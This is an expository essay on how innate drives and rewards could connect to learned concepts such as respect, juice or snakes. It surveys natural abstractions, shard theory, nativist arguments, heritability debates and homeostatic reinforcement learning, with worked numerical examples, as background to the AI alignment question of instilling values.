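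For respect, the obvious parts are the people in the group. If everyone agrees on your standing, a few weeks with either half of the group should reveal it, and it should explain why both halves treat you alike. A small group with a settled order might come close. But gossip also makes people behave alike, so your standing doesn't fully explain the similarity and mediation fails. If one faction admires you and another despises you, neither faction's behaviour reveals how the whole group regards you. Even Rita's behaviour suggests different levels of respect depending on who she is with. Whether respect qualifies therefore depends on the group and on how Alice and Bob divide it, and the theorem assumes they have already agreed on the division.

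Even for a concept that qualifies, the theorem shows only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, not what the function is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. People can do this by talking and pointing at things, but a steering circuit can't. Every cortex might contain the information needed to compute respect but store it in a different place and format. The circuit would also need to pick out respect from all the other natural latents, including temperature and the biases of coins. Shared concepts make the pointers problem easier, because each brain has something to point to, but they don't solve it.

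### Reward as evidence about values

Wentworth and Lorell also try to explain how people find out which concepts they value. Their 2024 essay, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, starts with the common remark that someone thought they wanted something but was disappointed when they tried it. A person who says this is correcting a belief about their own values. Facts about the outside world don't settle what a person should want, so Wentworth and Lorell ask where the evidence for such beliefs comes from. Their answer is that people use reward to revise beliefs about their values, much as they use sights and sounds to revise beliefs about anything else.

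In the essay's example, a person eats escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then he hears that they are ant larvae, imagines eating them alive, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how good they are. When somebody else tells him that they are very healthy, he raises his estimate without any new reward, because he already values health. Finally, he reflects that putting insects in his mouth would disgust him automatically, so his disgust is weak evidence about his values, and he partly undoes the earlier cut.

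Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a dish conflicts with his values. If it does, it will certainly disgust him, and if it doesn't, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will. Feeling disgust would raise the 20 per cent to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83 per cent. But suppose he knows that the dish contains insects, and that insects disgust him 90 per cent of the time even when the dish doesn't conflict with his values. Then disgust would raise the 20 per cent only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 22 per cent, so he would learn almost nothing from it.

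On this account, people treat reward as evidence about what they value, not as the thing they value. If someone valued reward itself, she would have good reason to take a drug that made her feel respected. But if she treats reward as evidence, she would expect the drug to feel good whatever her values were, so the feeling wouldn't persuade her that the drug was worth taking. This fits how many people think about such drugs, though it has to be reconciled with the rats that neglected eating to stimulate their own brains.

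The proposal is attractive for values about latent variables, because ordinary facts can bear on them, as the fact about health did. But the evidence for it is mainly how people talk, and a system that only adjusted its urges might learn to talk the same way. The essay describes values as a high-level structure in the mind, distinct from stated preferences, choices and momentary pleasure, but does not explain what would make a belief about them true. It also assumes that imagining larvae can produce disgust. This requires a fixed circuit that already responds to a thought, and explaining how it could do so is the same grounding problem.

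### Do separately trained networks converge?

Researchers can test the natural abstraction hypothesis by training many artificial neural networks and comparing their internal representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as a sign that learners converge.

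Huh's team gave 1,024 images to vision networks and the matching captions to language models. For each item i, they found the k = 10 items that each network represented most similarly, its nearest neighbours, and calculated the share that two networks a and b had in common:

sᵢ = |Nᵃ(i) ∩ Nᵇ(i)| / k.

More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision networks, but the overlap was modest. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report an average overlap of 0.135 for one pair of networks, or between one and two neighbours in ten. Chance would produce about 0.01.

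Part of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity rise with a network's width even if two networks have nothing in common, and that searching for the best-matching pair of layers favours deeper networks. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched images, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffled pairs produced. They tested 204 combinations of a vision network and a language model. The correction reduced the correlation between the language model's ability and one common measure, which compares the overall arrangement of the items, from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on which items are neighbours in both networks, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which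 items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

The agreement may extend beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joined all the items in each network's representation with the set of links that had the smallest total length, then compared which links the networks shared. All 204 combinations shared more links than chance would explain, and more capable networks generally shared more. Distances again agreed poorly. Scores fell to between 35 and 39 per cent of their original level when a shared link counted for less if its length differed between networks, with a 10 per cent mismatch reducing its weight to about two fifths. A rule ten times stricter reduced scores to less than 6 per cent of the original level.

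Koepke and colleagues make a more damaging criticism, which applies to both studies because their sets were the same size as Huh's. In a set of 1,024 items, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues used 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a set that large, a vision network might match a photograph of a car to other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption to captions about the same model of car. The score held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the set, to 1 per cent of all items, which tests for agreement on broad categories. The trend that Huh's team reported also levelled off for recent language models when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge, although it partly continued on two older benchmarks.

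Two networks of the same kind, whether vision networks or language models, agreed much better and continued to share many neighbours in the larger sets. People have the same senses, so their concepts may well agree more closely than those of a vision network and a language model. Some values also need more agreement than others. Two learners who agree on what counts as food could share a goal of finding it, but recognising a slight from Rita may depend on the kind of fine distinction on which the networks disagreed.

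### Concepts of the body and of other people

Experiments with images and captions don't test concepts such as hunger and respect. The nearest evidence comes from comparing language models with people. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. On how good or bad a word's meaning is, both models' ratings correlated with people's at above 0.90. On scales for the senses and for movement, the median correlations were only 0.35 and 0.57. On one of these scales, interoception (sensing the body's internal state), GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other, but GPT-3.5 did not. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* also finds that models match people less well on sensory and motor ratings than on other properties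 of words, and that newer models do better.

Models match people much less closely when nobody tells them which properties to consider. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list what came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, internal states and emotions, social properties, and verbal associations. The models mentioned internal states much less often than people do and relied more on verbal associations. The best model's answers correlated at 0.37 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. When the models instead rated nouns on scales that included emotion and social content, the best correlation was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between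 people. So the models have much of the information but don't use it as people do when listing what comes to mind.

The models' answers also resembled one another more than they resembled people's, so a value defined by the concepts these models share would not necessarily be a human value.

Research on emotion concepts supports the hypothesis better. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares how six related language models represent 171 emotions. In each model, between seven and eight of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours came from the same family of emotions. The main dimension along which the emotions varied matched human ratings of pleasantness, and a second matched ratings of arousal, though less closely. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a significant match with human ratings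 in 36 of the 42 layers of one model and 17 of the 32 layers of another. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) finds that pleasantness and arousal also organise emotion concepts in two languages.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) finds a common arrangement of emotions in five models, but a direction that represents an emotion in one model can't simply be copied into another. Researchers first have to train a mapping between the two models. A steering circuit faces much the same difficulty with human brains, and there is no researcher to train the mapping.

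It's also unclear why the models agree. The paper on small models considers several explanations, including the way people encode emotion in language, but does not establish which is right. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training text already contains the products of human senses and social life, so a model can use these products without having senses or a social life itself. A language model might then represent shame much as people do because people wrote about shame, rather than because the world leads every learner to that concept. To test the natural abstraction hypothesis on hunger or respect, researchers would need learners that have bodies to feed and live in groups but don't learn from human text.

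## Whether genes can point to a learned concept

Even if every human brain formed the same concept of respect, a steering circuit would still have to find it. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that genes can't build a circuit that does this. His main example is the fear of death, but the argument applies equally to respect. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that Turner had badly underestimated what genes can do.

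### Concepts without an address

Turner begins with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The engineer expects the AI to learn a fairly human concept of a tree, and plans a utility function that counts the trees in the AI's world model. But the engineer has to write the function before training begins, when nobody can tell which circuits will encode trees or in what form. The same difficulty applies to genes, which have to specify a child's innate circuits before the child has learned anything.

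Genes can only connect an innate circuit to something in a predictable place, and the location of the neurons that come to represent death is no more predictable than that of the neurons that represent Rita. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that becomes active whenever a person thinks about death, so they can't make people fear death by connecting such a circuit to fear. Turner applies the same reasoning to thinking of one's family, noticing that somebody has higher status, suspecting a swindle and considering an affair.

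He doesn't deny that genes shape the whole adult brain, including its concept of death. The engineer also shapes the AI's concept of a tree by choosing the training data and the learning algorithm, but can't tell from those choices when the AI is thinking about trees.

Byrnes, whose work influenced Turner's, adds that most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within the same millimetre. But to attach fear to the concept directly, genes would need to pick out individual neurons, which requires more precision than that. Byrnes doubts that the fear of death is innate, but he thinks genes could produce such a fear indirectly, with the help of learning.

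Turner accepts that genes can connect circuits to the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places, so genes could specify a circuit that detects cute faces in those signals and triggers a reward. This circuit would respond to a pattern of light and wouldn't need access to the learned concept of a baby.

Turner also considers whether learned concepts might form in predictable places. Every sighted person learns to detect edges, then shapes, then people, and each stage might settle in a reliable position relative to the one before. An innate circuit could then access the concept of a person at its usual location. Turner objects that people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain, so the circuit would access the wrong location and they would lose whatever it contributed to caring about others. Since blind people do care about others,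 he concludes that the circuit either matters little or doesn't exist.

This is a good argument against any theory in which caring about people depends entirely on one location that vision determines. It is weaker if the brain has several ways to reach the same result. Blind children hear voices and feel touch, and circuits for those senses could do for them what a visual circuit does for sighted children. Turner also acknowledges that checking a location is only one way an innate circuit might detect a concept.

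He presents three options, at least one of which must be true:

1. The problem of locating learned concepts is soluble, and the genes have solved it.
2. The genes have solved it in some way that AI engineers cannot copy.
3. The genes cannot directly reach most of the concepts that matter to people.

Turner favours the third option. If he is right, people come to love their families without any innate circuit that detects thoughts about families, and engineers might be able to give an AI values in a similarly indirect way. But the options aren't mutually exclusive. Genes might be able to point to a handful of learned concepts that mattered a great deal to our ancestors, but not to thousands of others.

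Turner first put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people below 4 per cent. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, he gave about an 8 per cent chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events. In late August 2022 he lowered this to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had attributed pecking to innate forces, and Daniel Lehrman objected that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman was right to ask how the behaviour develops, but his objection seems a poor reason to lower the estimate. Chicks reliably end up pecking whatever we call the process, and reliable development might also connect a drive to a concept.

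### A child learns to want juice

If genes can't point to concepts, people must acquire their values in some other way. In 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, proposed one called shard theory. Like Byrnes, they assume that most of the brain learns from scratch. They also assume that it builds its world model by learning to predict, and that it learns from reward. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that certain contexts activate. On this view, a person's values are a large collection of shards.

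*Shard Theory*, a later essay that asks whether the theory is true of humans, retells the theory's example of a baby who likes juice. The baby grabs a pouch, drinks, and gets a reward when an innate circuit detects the sugar. The brain then strengthens the activity that led up to the reward, a process called credit assignment. At first that activity is little more than the impulse to grab a pouch within reach. Later the baby gets juice after crawling towards a pouch, and later still after working out where one might be. By then the baby has a world model, and the juice shard favours plans that, according to that model, end with drinking juice.

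Pope and Turner describe the process in words, but a standard rule from the psychology of learning shows how reward could find the right concept without an address. Let xᵢ be 1 when concept i is active and 0 when it isn't, and let wᵢ be the value the brain has attached to that concept. The brain expects a reward of V = Σ wᵢxᵢ and receives r. Each value then changes by

Δwᵢ = α(r − V)xᵢ,

where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose that α is 0.1, that juice gives a reward of 1, and that the child starts with no value attached to "pouch" or "juice". The first drink raises both to 0.1. If every pouch is full, both concepts are always active together and each ends up with a value of 0.5. Then the child meets an empty pouch. Only "pouch" is active, the child expects 0.5 and gets nothing, and the value of "pouch" falls to 0.45. After enough full and empty pouches, "juice" has a value close to 1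 and "pouch" has a value close to 0.

The genes had to supply only a detector for sugar. The reward signal can go everywhere at once because it only changes the values of concepts that are active at the time. It doesn't matter which neurons represent juice, or whether they are the same in any two children.

Shard theory can explain the hungry person's interest in the new restaurant in much the same way. She has eaten at many restaurants, usually when she was hungry and food was especially rewarding, so feeling hungry is part of the context that activates the shards that formed from those meals. If her world model classes the new restaurant with the others, it falls under a concept that already has value, and she doesn't need to have been there.

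Several shards may be active at once, and Pope and Turner compare how the brain chooses a plan to bidding. One reader noticed that this resembles how the lamprey, a jawless fish, selects its actions. As the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes it, separate regions of the lamprey's brain promote different actions, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and the striatum selects whichever is promoted most strongly. This makes competition between shards more plausible, but it doesn't show that experience creates the competitors, since each region seems to specialise in a behaviour that lampreys have always needed.

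Shard theory is hard to test directly because a person's shards should depend on the details of their past rewards. Its defenders suggest testing its assumptions instead. They accept that the theory would probably fail if the brain didn't learn from reward, or if the mind had evolved specialised modules for most of what people care about.

### A friend's smile

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, applies the theory to friendship. When you see a friend smile, your brain's reward system responds. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke, and over time you acquire a friendship shard.

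Turner's limit on genes allows this, because an innate circuit could detect a smile through the eyes. But the reward depends on the smile, whereas people want the regard that a smile usually expresses. Suppose a child has separate concepts for "she is smiling" and "she thinks well of me", and that some smiles are only polite. A circuit that detects smiles will reward polite and sincere ones equally. Under the learning rule above, "she is smiling" gains all the value, as "juice" did, and "she thinks well of me" gains none, so the child would grow up wanting smiles rather than regard.

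A learner that looks ahead might value other people's good opinion as a means to future smiles and help. But this doesn't explain why people mind being mocked behind their backs even when they expect never to find out.

Pope and Turner could answer instead that the order of learning matters. A small child may have a concept of her friend long before she can separate a smile from the feeling behind it, so the early rewards make her care about the friend. Once she does, she would not trade the friend for photographs of smiles. This seems closer to how people feel about their friends. However, this answer relies on early values surviving later rewards that would favour something cruder, and the simple learning rule does nothing to protect them. A commenter on *Shard Theory* thinks the theory is right about very basic reinforcement learners, but wonders whether larger and more complex ones develop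 higher-level goals.

### Values learned through language

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, gives language a much larger role, describing human values as mainly linguistic concepts that people learn from those around them. He expects many details of his account to be wrong.

In Millidge's account, the cortex learns to predict what it will sense, including what people say. The basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, learn from basic rewards such as food and from pain. These rewards and pain dominate decisions when somebody is starving or in danger. A person with enough food and a safe home gets few such strong signals, so most of their decisions are left open. They make those decisions by asking what they should do, and they answer from a world model full of other people's opinions.

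A concept like honesty can then affect behaviour in two ways. The person can imagine what an honest person would do and follow that plan, much as one might ask a language model to continue a story about an honest character. The cortex can also send signals to the areas that compute reward, so acting honestly becomes rewarding and the brain trains itself to do it. Millidge compares this to the way people stop being afraid of a snake once they realise it is only a photograph.

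Millidge thinks value also spreads between concepts that people often hear together. Suppose the brain represents each concept as a list of numbers z and computes its value as a weighted sum, w·z. If X has value 1 and Y has value 0, and hearing them mentioned together moves Y's representation halfway towards X's, then Y's value rises to 0.5, even though nothing rewarding has happened and nobody has given a reason to like Y. He thinks this is how propaganda works, and why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to go together.

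This fits the example of Rita fairly well. By adulthood, you have heard people use "stupid" as an insult thousands of times. Even if you have never heard a remark like hers, it can hurt because your world model connects its meaning to a concept that already has a strong negative value.

But language can't be the whole explanation. Many animals that don't speak compete for rank, and infants respond to other people's faces before they understand praise. Words such as "good" and "stupid" must also get their value from somewhere. According to Millidge, it comes from people rewarding one another for living up to shared values and punishing violations. When the punishment is only a frown or a cold tone of voice, either some innate circuit must already make it unpleasant or the child must have learned what usually follows it.

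### Affect and the value function

Kaj Sotala had already connected concepts to reward in a different way. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that human values are concepts that carry affect, a positive or negative feeling, and that this affect encodes the brain's value function. In reinforcement learning, reward scores the present moment, while value also takes account of what is likely to follow. The value of a state s is

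V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

In Sotala's example, an action in state s₁ brings a reward, and a single action leads to s₁ from any of the states s₂ to s₅. If the reward is 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, s₁ has a value of 10 and each of the other four states has a value of 9. Sotala expects an animal to develop one concept that covers all four, even if they look nothing alike. For a hungry person, the four states might be standing outside a café, opening a full fridge, smelling a barbecue and remembering a sandwich in her bag. On this view, the brain doesn't have to search a finished world model for the concept of available food, because the reward shaped that concept as it formed.

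Sotala's evidence comes from an AI agent that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, the agent represented situations of similar value in similar ways even when they looked different, and separated situations that looked alike but differed in value. This is limited evidence about brains, because the agent was trained to estimate value. A brain that learns its concepts mostly by predicting what it will see and hear might organise them quite differently. If reward does shape concepts, people with different drives or histories of reward should form somewhat different concepts, which would make Wentworth's natural abstractions less widely shared.

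To encode value, affect has to change with the state of the body. Sotala cites experiments on rats, which normally dislike very salty water but begin to want it when they are short of salt, even before they have tasted it in that condition. This fits his account, but the simplest version of shard theory has trouble explaining it. The rats' earlier experience of the taste had been unpleasant, so past reward can't have built a shard that favours it. Something must have connected their new bodily need to what they remembered about salt.

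He also draws on the theory that emotions come from appraisals of a situation. People feel sad at the death of a parent and at the end of a first love, although the two events have no physical features in common. An innate circuit with access to the value function might be able to respond to both without the concept of loss, since a large and lasting fall in expected reward would indicate a loss, whatever the person had lost. This idea is attractive, but a fall in expected reward wouldn't be enough to produce the hurt that Rita causes, because many other disappointments also lower expected reward and few of them feel like an insult.

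Sotala thinks some concepts remain valuable after the original reward has gone, while others lose their appeal. Someone who first valued respect for what it brought could therefore come to want it for its own sake. Sotala doesn't explain what determines which concepts last, and he says the account is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. He is also unsure whether to identify value with affect, because people can crave things they don't enjoy.

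### What experience cannot teach

The opposing case begins with David Hume's claim that you can't derive how things ought to be from facts about how they are. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, apply this to learning. Animals can learn facts about the world through their senses, but they can't sense a thing's value. A baby is precious to its parent, a meal to a predator, a home to a parasite and an obstacle to some other animal. All four could have perfect information about the baby and still act differently toward it. The difference must come from the animals, and ultimately from natural selection.

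They then argue that one innate standard could not produce all human motives. They ask the reader to imagine a program that chose food for its kindness and friends for their flavour and calories. People need standards for judging food, mates, children, allies and predators, and the standards for each are useless for the others. If no shared starting point could generate two sets of standards, evolution must have supplied at least two. The list of innate standards grows quickly and includes a preference for social approval over disapproval.

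They then argue that innate motives require innate concepts, because a preference has to be a preference for something. An animal can't prefer to keep its distance from snakes unless it can recognize them. The system they propose uses shape and movement to label an object as a snake, estimates how far it is from the animal or its young, and produces a more unpleasant feeling the closer it gets. The system also learns from others, but selectively. A monkey that sees another monkey react fearfully to a snake becomes more afraid of snakes, but seeing the same reaction to a rabbit doesn't make it more afraid of rabbits.

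Snakes are a much better example for nativists than juice. A child can safely learn about juice by drinking it, but an animal that learns about snakes by being bitten may die. Tooby and colleagues add that children in American cities often fear snakes, spiders and the dark, but rarely fear cars, stoves and stairs, which are far more likely to hurt them. A learner with no innate bias should show the opposite pattern. Other researchers have since suggested that people innately tend to notice snake-like shapes and then easily learn to fear snakes. This still requires some innate detector, though a detector that directs attention is simpler than one that produces fear.

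Tooby and colleagues also doubt that children simply absorb values from the people around them. Children refuse food that their parents urge on them, and teenagers at religious schools often reject what they are taught about sex. A motive that develops despite discouragement from the people around someone can't have come from their encouragement. This is a serious problem for any account that relies as heavily on culture as Millidge's does. However, he leaves room for basic rewards, and teenagers also learn from other teenagers.

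The argument from Hume shows that some values must be innate, but Turner and Pope already accept this, since their theory starts from innate rewards. Tooby and colleagues say that the real debate is about the size of the innate core. The step from innate motives to innate concepts is weaker, because evolution can specify a target by its effects on the body and leave the animal to learn what causes them. The baby with the juice, for example, needs only a circuit that responds to sugar after the baby has swallowed some, not an innate concept of food.

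For some motives, however, no such effect arrives in time. Taste doesn't distinguish a brother from a stranger, and the genetic harm from incest appears only in the next generation, if the couple has children at all. An aversion to sex with siblings therefore requires some way to identify siblings beforehand. Respect may pose the same problem, because no sense organ detects it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what an innate concept contains. Tooby and colleagues expect evolution to supply the simplest feature that reliably picks out the right things, rather than give a baby an adult's idea of a snake or a man. They call this feature a minimal sufficient specification. A single sensory cue might be enough to separate males from females, and experience would then fill in a richer concept. By "innate" they mean that a feature develops reliably in the species' normal environments,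 even if learning contributes to it. Turner's cute-face detector, which he has no objection to, would count as an innate concept by this standard.

### What heritability measures

Miller bases his criticism on differences between people. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he argues that shard theory is a version of the blank slate and that behaviour genetics has refuted it. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that goes with genetic differences:

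h² = variance associated with genes / total variance.

Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' scores on some measure correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins' at 0.35, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.50.

Miller cites a 2015 analysis that combined 2,748 publications, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 49 per cent, and growing up in the same family usually made very little difference. He reports a heritability of about 40 per cent for political values, and lists evidence that tastes in food, religious belief, moral intuitions and vegetarianism are also heritable. Heritability tends to rise with age, whereas he thinks shard theory implies that genes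 matter most before birth and experience takes over afterwards. He also cites brain-imaging studies that find genetic influence on the structure of the cortex, the region that is supposed to learn from scratch.

These findings rule out any theory in which values depend only on upbringing, but shard theory allows for genetic influence. Pope's rough guess is that genes explain about half of the variation in values. The learning rule from the juice example suggests one way genes could influence values. If two people have identical experiences, and one gets a reward of 1 from a smile while the other gets 1.5, both will attach value to the situations that bring smiles, but the second will attach 50% more. Identical twins would therefore resemble each other in how much they want their colleagues' approval, even though no gene refers to colleagues. Genes could also affect the speed of learning,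 the amount of curiosity or the initial wiring of a region of cortex.

Turner makes the same point about mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution can hardly have provided a concept of algebra. Political values are similar, since nobody supposes people are born with the idea of a particular party. Byrnes explains the effect of age in a similar way. A woman whose innate rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing won't become an authoritarian during a sheltered childhood in which she never hears them. As an adult she meets more people and reads more books, so she has more chances to find views that suit her.

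Heritability can also be low for a drive that is entirely innate. If everyone had the same innate hunger circuit, genes would explain none of the remaining differences in how hungry people get, and the heritability of hunger would be zero. So heritability, whether high or low, doesn't show whether genes specify a concept.

One commenter on *The heritability of human values* agreed that human values are largely genetic but objected that heritability couldn't support Miller's conclusions. Miller asked for a better measure, and the commenter had none. Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, go further and deny that heritability measures the relative contributions of nature and nurture at all. Another critic pointed out that most twin studies compare people within one culture, so they can find that families make little difference while missing a large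 effect of the culture those families share.

Miller's second argument, which doesn't depend on heritability, is that genes don't need access to a finished adaptation to produce it. Mutations change how the body develops, and useful changes spread. If genes did need that access, there would be no hearts or retinas. Pope replied that the limit concerns how a fixed circuit connects to a learned world model. A retina develops in much the same form in everyone, so other parts of the body can evolve to fit it. Natural selection can't fit a circuit to a concept of Rita, because no previous generation had that concept.

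This reply works well for Rita but less well for "person" or "snake". People have always had reason to learn those concepts, so a reliable way of connecting drives to them had plenty of time to evolve. Miller is right that an adaptation can succeed before anyone explains it. But evidence that people behave as if such a connection existed doesn't show how it works, which was Turner's question.

### From an innate detector to a learned idea

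Even a strong nativist account needs to explain how innate fears connect to learned concepts. Suppose people have the snake detector that Tooby and colleagues describe. Someone tells you there is a snake in your sleeping bag. You can't see it, so the detector has no shape or movement to respond to, but you are frightened anyway. The word "snake" and the learned concept behind it must have triggered the fear.

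The learned concept may have grown out of the innate one. If the cortex starts with a crude snake-recognising circuit in a fixed place, and experience adds words and facts to it, the fear attached to the circuit at birth will stay attached to the richer concept. Genes could then point to that concept through the original circuit. This is the best reply a nativist can make to Turner, but it depends on whether the cortex contains such starting points, which Byrnes denies. It would also cover only concepts with an ancient core. "Person" and "snake" are plausible candidates, but "she thinks my politics are stupid" would still have to get its force in some other way.

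Alternatively, the innate detector and the learned concept may begin separately, and the brain may connect them because they are often active at the same time. Jacob Cannell, who thinks evolution did solve Turner's problem, believes simple innate detectors pick out learned concepts in this way early in life. Jan Kulveit, another critic of Turner, instead thinks the cortex becomes connected to older regulatory circuits by learning to predict the bodily states those circuits control.

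## Hunger and other drives as body states kept in balance

Hunger can be described as a drive that tends to return the body's energy level to a set point, without mentioning food. Genes can build a sensor for that level and a circuit that responds when it falls, whatever the animal turns out to eat. The animal can then learn which things in the world restore its energy. If drives work like this, a person can learn that restaurants relieve hunger without her genes having to specify the concept of a restaurant.

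The drive is also easier to specify through sensors than in terms of physics. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes how one part of the hypothalamus responds to hormones in the blood. Leptin reflects the amount of stored fat, insulin reflects the supply of carbohydrate, and ghrelin reflects hunger. A circuit that responds to a few hormones doesn't need a list of every form of energy the body can use. But because the drive's goal is defined by these signals, a drug that imitated the right hormones could in principle satisfy it on an empty stomach.

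### Reward as a fall in drive

Psychologists in the 1940s and 1950s mostly followed Clark Hull, who held that things are rewarding because they reduce a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin turned this idea into mathematics and joined it to reinforcement learning. Their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, describes the body at any moment as a list of regulated quantities H = (h₁, …, h_N), such as blood sugar, temperature and the concentration of salts. Each has a set point hᵢ*. The drive D is the distance of the body from its set points:

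D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants that control the shape of the function. If an event changes the body by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose energy is the only quantity, its set point is 100, and D is the squared distance between the energy level and the set point. A meal raises energy by 20.

| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
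|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 95 | 115 | 25 | 225 | −200 |

The same meal rewards a hungry animal but mildly punishes one that is nearly full. Earlier models multiplied the size of the meal by the size of the deficit, which would give rewards of 800, 200 and 100 in these cases, so a larger meal was always more rewarding to an animal below its set point. Keramati and Gutkin's rule predicts instead that a meal can be too large. At a level of 90, a meal worth 10 gives a reward of 100, a meal worth 20 gives nothing and a meal worth 30 gives −300.

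With the right constants, one need can also make satisfying another less rewarding. Setting n to 4 and m to 2 leaves the table unchanged, because the drive for a single quantity is still the squared distance. But if the animal is also 60 units short of water, the meal at an energy level of 60 lowers the total drive from about 3,940 to about 3,622, so the meal's reward falls from 1,200 to 317. This fits experiments in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and calcium deficiency reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

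### Why seeking this reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an animal that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point. With γ again as the discount factor, the discounted rewards along a path that ends at the set point add up to

D₀ − D₁ + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting drive D₀ is the same whatever the animal does. The sum in the last bracket is the total discounted drive along the path, and it reduces the total reward as long as γ is below 1. The path with the most reward is therefore the one with the least deviation.

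Suppose an animal starts at a level of 60, with γ = 0.9. If it eats two meals straight away, it receives rewards of 1,200 and then 400, for a discounted total of 1,560. If it first fasts until its level falls to 40 and then eats three meals, it loses 2,000 and then gains 2,000, 1,200 and 400, for a discounted total of about 1,064. Without discounting, both paths would total 1,600. The animal would then have no reason to avoid the fast, or even a much more dangerous one, because the rewards during recovery would cancel the losses during the decline.

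Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to stay stable, which may explain behavior that can look like mere impatience. But this need arises only because their model bases reward on changes in drive. If an animal instead suffered at each moment in proportion to its current drive, it would avoid the fast without discounting, because its total suffering would be 5,600 with the fast and 400 without it.

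The proof also requires that all the paths compared end at the set point, and that the animal correctly judges how much each thing it eats will change its body. It concerns the best possible behaviour, which a real animal still has to learn.

Learning could be fatal if an animal had to visit dangerous states to learn that they were bad. In a simulation, Keramati and Gutkin started an agent with no knowledge 30 units from its set point and let it move its internal state up or down by one unit per step. It never strayed more than 40 units from the set point in a million steps, because each small move away was slightly punishing and made the next such move less likely. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61. This answers part of the nativist argument from snakes, since an animal can learn to avoid starvation without starving. It doesn't cover snakebites,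 because a bite moves the body a long way in a single step.

### How food concepts gain value

A meal takes time to digest, but animals find food rewarding as soon as they taste it. To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal uses taste and smell to estimate how the food will change its body's state. The reward is D(H) − D(H + K̂), where K̂ is the estimate, while the body's state changes by the true amount K. The estimate can come from evolution, from learning or from both.

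The separation between K̂ and K explains the results of an experiment on thirst. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water, which was then disconnected and replaced with a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals quickly learned to peck it, then stopped once they had drunk enough. For the other group, it delivered the same amount of water straight to the stomach through a tube, and they never learned to peck it. Yet related experiments found that water satisfied animals' thirst equally well by either route. In the model, water delivered straight to the stomach changes K but leaves K̂ at zero, so it relieves thirst without teaching the animal to seek it. The same reasoning may explain why few people would choose an intravenous drip over a meal. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin,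 2025) describes an exception, a study in which mice learned to prefer fluids according to how well they rehydrated the body.

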